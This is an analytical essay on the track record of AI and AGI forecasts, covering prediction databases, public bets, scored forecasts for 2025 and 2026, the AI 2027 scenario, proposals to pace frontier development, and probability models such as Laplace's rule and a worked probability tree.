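According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "between 2020 and 2040" became 2030. If someone gave a year for a 50% chance of AI, he used that year. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about superintelligence or partial AI.

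The joke that AI is always twenty years away has some truth in it. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between the two groups. Experts' dates were also often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong no matter when AGI arrives. The predictions gave little support to a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

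Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suspected that newer forecasters were making the same mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this inference is weak. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 32 years away. Failed predictions must therefore be shorter than average for their time. If they still look like the whole collection, later forecasters must have made fewer long predictions than earlier ones, which means the two groups behaved differently.

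AI Impacts also removed duplicates and survey averages from the data, which left 65 predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the six from before 1980 all predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the founders were unusually optimistic. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people who worked on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who announced a date in public tended to give one about a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys.

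### Whether the famous failures are typical

Muehlhauser objects that such collections are a biased sample of what experts thought. About 70% of the 65 predictions come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which commissioned the search, belonged to that circle of futurists, so the researchers the institute hired may have collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find.

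Most early papers on AI gave no date. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to say so in print, since it was less exciting than an optimistic prediction. The earliest known survey, from 1972, suggests that optimists were a minority. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, correctly expected them to take more than 50 years.

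Optimists also failed to persuade some well-informed listeners. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's view of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce said he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer might eventually do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

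This objection limits what the famous failed predictions show about the field as a whole, but it doesn't excuse them. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. Muehlhauser admits that he might have believed them if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the subject and had talked mostly to optimists.

### What sceptics said machines would not do

Sceptics' predictions are harder to score because they seldom include a date. A prediction that machines will never do something can be proved wrong but never right, unless it is limited to a period such as the next twenty years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old long-range forecasts of every kind were also hard to score, because they were often too vague to check and rarely came with a probability.

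Some early sceptics made definite claims. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which computers can't have. Phones now translate between dozens of languages, so either translation doesn't need intuition or computers can have it. In 1966 the US advisory committee ALPAC said only that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of scientific text, and it was right for decades.

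Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the most accurate predictions. In 1963 he wrote that he didn't expect many spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two", unless there was a breakthrough in the study of the brain. No such breakthrough came in that time. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might take a machine in which no single component had an easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well, although he thought the machine might require a new type of computer, and today's networks run on digital ones.

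In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple kinds of neural network could not do certain things. Their proofs were correct, but funders treated this limit on simple networks as a reason to give up on the whole approach, and funding for all neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing. Similarly, Muehlhauser judges Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI largely correct about the rule-based programs of the day. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with rules, and many of those statements, read literally, have turned out false.

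Two specific claims that more recent sceptics made about language failed within a few years. One was Marcus's claim about a common-sense question involving a polyester salad, and the other was Landgrebe and Smith's claim about data for conversations.

In 2022, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, offered a bet to people who expected AGI soon. The bet listed high scores on tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also listed a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at about human speed without breaking any, and a Tesla that drove 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened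 by the end of 2025. By then, models had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad and were scoring above 90% on the mathematics test, so the two had lost in substance, even if they might not have lost on a strict reading of the terms. No robot had met the dishwashing condition, however.

### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus has offered to bet on his doubts more often than most sceptics. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022). In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus was right about the 2025 forecast, since systems at the end of that year still failed at much that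 ordinary people can do.

His most detailed bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts.
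4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

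The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task nobody has tried if AI could do it at modest cost. The guide for modest cost is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Using a separate system for each task would not qualify, though some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

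At these odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair (20,000 ÷ 22,000). On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a small group of forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025.

Events since then have helped Brundage, including GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games and AI's computer-checked proofs. It is less clear whether these proofs count as discoveries made with little human help, because Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks, so if it can write neither prizewinning books nor prizewinning screenplays, it has to succeed at everything else, including the discoveries. Many people would also say that a machine could be generally intelligent without being able to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, so Marcus could win the bet even if AGI arrived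 before the deadline.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a year or two ahead are much easier to check. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found only weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, reports that in 2022 and 2023 language models improved faster than most experts had expected.

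AI Digest (2025) asked people around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 replied. Epoch AI helped score the results.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
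| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did, but the group didn't overestimate progress in general. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later, so one-year accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-range date to trust.

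The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because the survey would have seriously underestimated progress if OpenAI had not announced its o3 model while responses were still open. The model scored 24%, already more than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. Later respondents gave higher forecasts, which raised the overall median to 40%.

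Outdated baseline figures contributed to two of the biggest misses. The survey listed 35% as the best score on Cybench, when a government institute had already measured 45%. It also listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters who knew the true total and expected it to triple would still have predicted too little, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

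### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group scored its predictions for the first year and concluded that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development that takes a year in the scenario would take about a year and a half.

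AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI sped up research less than the forecasters had expected, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

The 65% is an average across categories, which the authors preferred because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of what their model implied, but only two thirds as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

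During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's group moved its predicted dates later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding fully in 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In November 2026, the group announced that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but an estimate that can move by years and back again within two years depends heavily on the latest results.

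### Forecasts for 2026

Most of the errors in 2026 have been underestimates. In spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, though another account of METR's results gives about 4 hours. By either figure, roughly the progress the experts expected over eight months came in less than three weeks.

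The forecasters could have come closer by extrapolating. If the 80% horizon grew about tenfold a year, as the 50% horizon had, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of December. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected them in 2028.

People who study these trends for a living have also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by December. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

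Cotra had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier one by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance for each harder one. These probabilities implied that it would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She scored the tasks in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). With more than four months left, AI had probably managed three of the easier ones: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, making a passable visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at the mathematical olympiad. Of the harder ones, it had arguably done the mathematics for a paper in a top journal, though perhaps not the writing. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

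The largest error was about the Riemann hypothesis. A week before it was proved, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still much later than 2026.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why some things are hard to forecast. They distinguished progress by "grind", such as the steady improvement of computer chips, from progress that needs a new insight. People can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom guess when someone will solve a famous problem. Armstrong and Sotala took the problem's age as a hint that it wouldn't be solved soon. They were right that such a forecast needs very wide margins, which have to allow for an early proof as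 well as a late one.

Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. One betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

### Benchmarks and real-world effects

Forecasters underestimated some of AI's effects on the world in 2025 and overestimated others. AI revenue grew much faster than they expected, but public concern grew less, and the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's main problem barely rose. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were worse than forecasts of benchmark scores partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from.

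Sceptics have misjudged revenue too. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus), describes Remmelt's bet of $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. A crash required at least two of the following: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was already running at more than twelve times its threshold.

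Optimistic forecasts have done worst on physical work and on tasks that involve many people. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts from 2016 with what had happened by 2023. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, which hadn't happened. AI had also failed to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which researchers had expected by 2020, although that task is neither physical nor social. Cotra's results in 2026 look similar. AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, but no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and she wasn't sure that one had managed a child's birthday party.

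Even within software, forecasts of what AI can do depend on the kind of task and how reliable the AI has to be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some programming jobs that take a person years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, it predicted only jobs that take a person hours or days.

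A forecast can be scored only if someone can say clearly whether the predicted event has happened. Cotra points out that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A record of such forecasts will tend to show AI reaching milestones earlier than predicted, and it contains little about the loosely defined work that fills most people's jobs.

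## Whether AGI is inevitable and what sets its date

AGI could be possible and still never be built, just as engineers could probably build a bridge across the Bering Strait but don't have to. Yet forecasters who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive often agree that it will, and about half of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey called it inevitable.

### From possible to inevitable

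Harris moves from saying AGI is possible to saying it is inevitable by assuming that people will keep improving their machines unless a catastrophe stops them. Van Rooij and colleagues criticised this kind of reasoning in the 2024 paper that presents their Ingenia theorem. They argued that AI researchers take the theoretical possibility that thinking is computation to mean that engineers can build a thinking machine in practice, and then claim that such a machine is inevitable and close. Their theorem doesn't rule out AGI, but this criticism is fair because each step needs its own evidence.

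The best argument that AGI is inevitable is that people will keep getting chances to build it. Suppose AGI is possible, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone builds it. The chance that nobody has built it after 200 years is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. But this assumes that people never stop trying. If each year also brings a 1% chance of something that ends the attempts for good, the chance that AGI is ever built is only about two in three (2 ÷ (2 + 1)).

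Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, but limits the word to whatever stops intelligent beings who can create intelligent systems from doing so. If it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be trivially true. He thought a loss of interest or a government ban was more likely than a war or a shortage of energy or money, though he found it far from obvious that any defeaters would arise.

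AGI is inevitable in the long run unless something permanently prevents it. A war that destroyed the chip factories might delay AGI by decades, but the survivors could rebuild the factories. Bans can lapse, and Chalmers doubted that prevention would work indefinitely. When he discussed the question at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't block such research, because a foreign power might then develop AGI first. So most obstacles would affect when AGI arrives more than whether it does.

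### Kelly's objections

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) recalled a panel of nine AI experts who all agreed that superhuman AI was inevitable and not far off. He named Harris among those who thought an AI takeover very likely. Kelly's objections are mainly to superintelligence, but several also apply to AGI.

He argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. He also thought that a mind built to do everything would do nothing especially well, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. But HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers at each task, so it doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. And trade-offs make a general machine worse than specialised machines, but not necessarily worse than people.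 A spreadsheet, for example, is slower than a program written for one calculation, but far faster than a person with a pencil.

Kelly's objection about cost is better. Any computer can imitate any other given unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. He therefore expected that imitating human thought closely would take something like human tissue, and that making a human would be cheaper. This is a good reason to doubt that brain emulation will ever be a business. It is a weaker objection to deep learning, because a machine can do a person's job without thinking as the person does. Kelly himself expected people to build many kinds of mind unlike our own.

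In 2017 he asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and found that only the inputs were growing that way. METR's time horizons are now one measure of output that has doubled every few months, though mostly for work that a computer can score. His point about inputs still partly holds, because scaling laws show that each further drop in a model's loss takes much more computation than the last.

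His final objection was to "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have written about them. Someone has to run experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow and die. This wouldn't prevent AGI, but it could slow any part of AI development that depends on real-world experiments.

### Proposals to slow down

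In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Pachocki and Amodei, called on the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow development if AI began to improve itself too fast for people to understand or control. Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they weren't asking for a pause.

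In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Before crossing one, for example, they might need a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Sam Altman endorsed the idea but Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would take effect.

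He wanted to base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that the companies' figures for loss per token aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other uses 1.6, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.75, so a rule against going below 0.8 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, provided the companies also tested their models on the same text.

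Amodei followed on 30 November with an outline for legislation. The outline included a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

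Anthropic itself had planned to start pretraining its next top model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, as reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would take six more generations to become extremely powerful, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

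He is right that these delays are short. Six weeks is less than half the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons. But Anthropic did postpone a training run that it could have started, which shows that development doesn't proceed by itself. A longer delay would need agreement among competitors. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote when he signed the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is a good reason to predict that companies will keep going, but that depends on a few companies and governments, which could decide otherwise.

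In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks it is a mistake to treat the odds of an AI disaster as fixed, because they depend on what developers and governments do. The odds of AGI by a given year depend on their decisions too. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the date would change under different policies. A single-date forecast can also affect the outcome, since a government that believes its rivals are certain to build AGI has less reason to hold back.

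Someone can believe that very capable machines are coming and still want limits. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now wants companies to agree on how fast to develop them.

### What seventy years without AGI imply

Chalmers thought many of AI's failed predictions had been reasonable when people made them, so their failure should significantly change our beliefs, though he wasn't sure in what way. One simple way to quantify this change is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession.

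The rule applies to repeated trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, p. It assumes that, before the first trial, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n failures in a row is

∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after n failures, the next m trials fail too. The chance of at least one success in those m trials is whatever remains:

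P = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

AI research got its name and its first workshop in 1956. If each year since then counts as one attempt to build AGI, one could say the field has failed 70 times. Someone who thinks only modern deep learning is a serious effort might count from AlexNet in 2012 instead.

| First year counted | Failures | AGI within 10 years | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
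| 1956 | 70 | 10/81 = 12% | 24/95 = 25% |
| 2012 | 14 | 10/25 = 40% | 24/39 = 62% |

The start date matters so much because the rule begins with a very generous assumption that only failures correct. With no failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI by 1966 a higher probability than almost anyone did at the time. Seventy failures lower the rule's probabilities a great deal, while fourteen lower them much less. Anyone who argued today that a new method had made all earlier attempts irrelevant could restart the count and claim a 91% chance of AGI within a decade.

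The rule also treats all years alike, although a year of work in 1960 involved a few dozen researchers and computers far less powerful than a phone. It ignores partial success, so the answer would be the same if AI had made no progress since 1956. It also doesn't allow for the possibility that success is impossible, so seventy years of failed attempts to build a perpetual motion machine would also give a 12% chance of building one within ten years.

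Tom Davidson tried to improve on this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI. He used what he called "semi-informative priors". Instead of assuming a 50% chance of success in the first year, he looked at how often ambitious research goals succeed and settled on roughly 1 in 300. If the first-year chance is 1 in k, the formula becomes

P = m/(n + m + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where k = 2. With k = 300, counting from 1956 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI within the next ten years and 6.1% by 2050. Counting from 2012 gives 3.1% and 7.1%. The start date now hardly matters, because the low starting chance has about the same effect as 299 earlier failures. But the result depends heavily on that starting chance of 1 in 300, and using 1 in 50 would give much higher numbers.

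Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in the number of researchers and the amount of computation, which gives recent years far more weight than the 1960s. His central estimate, combining several such approaches, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He meant it as a starting point that left out how close existing systems seemed to be to AGI. The estimate should now be higher to account for AI progress since 2021, but the method doesn't provide the size of the increase.

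The Riemann hypothesis shows how a long record of failure can mislead. Riemann proposed it in 1859, so by 2025, after 166 years without a proof, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of one in the following year at 1 in 168, or 0.6%. One success doesn't refute a low probability, since people can pick their example from many famous problems. But mathematicians worked without capable AI for most of those years, so their failures were weak evidence about what would happen once they had it. AGI forecasts face the same question of how well failures with old methods predict results with new ones.

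### What could delay AGI if deep learning is enough

Even if deep learning can lead to AGI, it could take a long time. Suppose AGI needs a training run a thousand times as large as today's biggest. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they will reach that size in five years. If shortages of chips or electricity reduce the growth to 40% a year, reaching it will take about 20 years. Better algorithms might reduce the computation needed, and Kaplan credits them with most of the recent progress at Anthropic, but nobody can schedule their discovery.

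The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic thinks possible. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because energy or chips run short. In another, people still set the direction, but AI makes them so productive that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI improves itself. Anthropic thinks a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of progress slowing. This is only moderate evidence against a stall, since a power shortage might not slow progress until shortly before the shortage became severe.

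Extra chips would do less for work that is hard to check. If it takes three years to find out whether a hospital's reorganisation worked, a system that learns from the results can complete only five rounds in 15 years. It could learn from thousands of hospitals at once, but only if they shared their records and tried different changes. Simulations would be faster, but Kelly notes that this is because they leave something out, and someone still has to check them against reality.

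### AI that looks for the missing ingredients

If present methods lack something important, AI might help to find it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured, where full autonomy means identifying a problem, solving it and putting the solution to use without human involvement.

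Anthropic based this estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. It doesn't mean that Claude produced 26% of the progress, because a model might lead hundreds of routine tasks while people have the few ideas that matter most. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mainly benchmark scores, may not reflect automation in practice. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. If AI were replacing researchers, companies should spend relatively more on computers and less on salaries.

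Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected much the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then at AI research. One company researcher thought a model that was excellent at programming would already be most of the way to being very good at AI research. Pachocki also expects rapid progress because, he argues, simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and AI might find many of them in quick succession, as it did with open problems in mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks this could lead to many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

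The contrary view is that such systems can't invent their successors. If LLMs can't produce truly new ideas, they can't produce the idea that would remove that limitation. They could still run experiments faster, but only on variations of what people had already thought of. The evidence on automation partly fits this view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in a benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful practice for research, but it doesn't require a system to come up with the original idea.

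This objection is weaker than it was before AI found new proofs of famous conjectures, and it applies more to some gaps than to others. A method for continual learning is fairly easy to test, because researchers can train a network on a series of tasks and measure what it forgets. AI could try thousands of candidates, even if a person supplied the original idea. Good judgement in loosely defined jobs is harder to search for this way because nobody has a quick test for it, so AI research is less likely to supply it.

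Faster research also has limits. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose AI does 90% of a research project twenty times as fast as people do, but the other 10% takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.045), or about 7. Even if AI did its share instantly, the factor would be only 10. The slow part might be human review, or a training run that takes months no matter how quickly it was designed.

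Successive improvements may also shrink, so even an endless series of them could add up to a modest total. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected the opposite, because small differences in ability can matter a great deal. He pointed out that Turing helped invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast it.

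### Combining the route and the date

A probability tree can show how these uncertainties interact, for example in estimating the chance of AGI by 2040. AGI here means a system that outperforms most professionals at desk work. All the numbers in this example are invented.

There is a 20% chance that a disaster or a deliberate limit prevents AGI before 2040. If neither does, there is a 50% chance that deep learning is enough, with the kinds of additions developers already know how to make. If it is enough, there is a 70% chance that slow feedback and shortages of chips, power or data don't delay AGI beyond 2040. If deep learning needs something more, there is a 40% chance that people and AI find it in time. If they find it, the chance of avoiding the same delays is only 50%, because less time remains.

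| What happens | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is enough, and AGI arrives by 2040 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 28% |
| Deep learning is enough, but practical limits delay AGI | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 12% |
| Researchers find what is missing, and AGI arrives by 2040 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 8% |
| Researchers find what is missing, but practical limits delay AGI | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 8% |
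| Researchers don't find what is missing in time | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 24% |
| A disaster or deliberate limit prevents AGI before 2040 | 0.2 | 20% |

The chance of AGI by 2040 is 28% + 8% = 36%. Now change only the chance of finding what is missing:

| Chance of finding what is missing | AGI by 2040, overall | If deep learning is enough | If something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 56% | 4% |
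| 40% | 36% | 56% | 16% |
| 80% | 44% | 56% | 32% |

The overall chance changes by only 14 percentage points, but the last two columns show that the argument about deep learning matters less if AI is very good at research. If AI is little help with new ideas, someone sure that deep learning is enough should put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 56%, and someone sure that something is missing should put it at 4%. If AI is very good at research, their estimates are 56% and 32%, so a critic can be right about what today's systems lack and still be badly wrong about the date.

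The tree leaves out some connections between its branches. AI that could find missing ingredients might also design better chips, which would make delays less likely. Such AI would also alarm governments, which might then impose limits they would otherwise have rejected.
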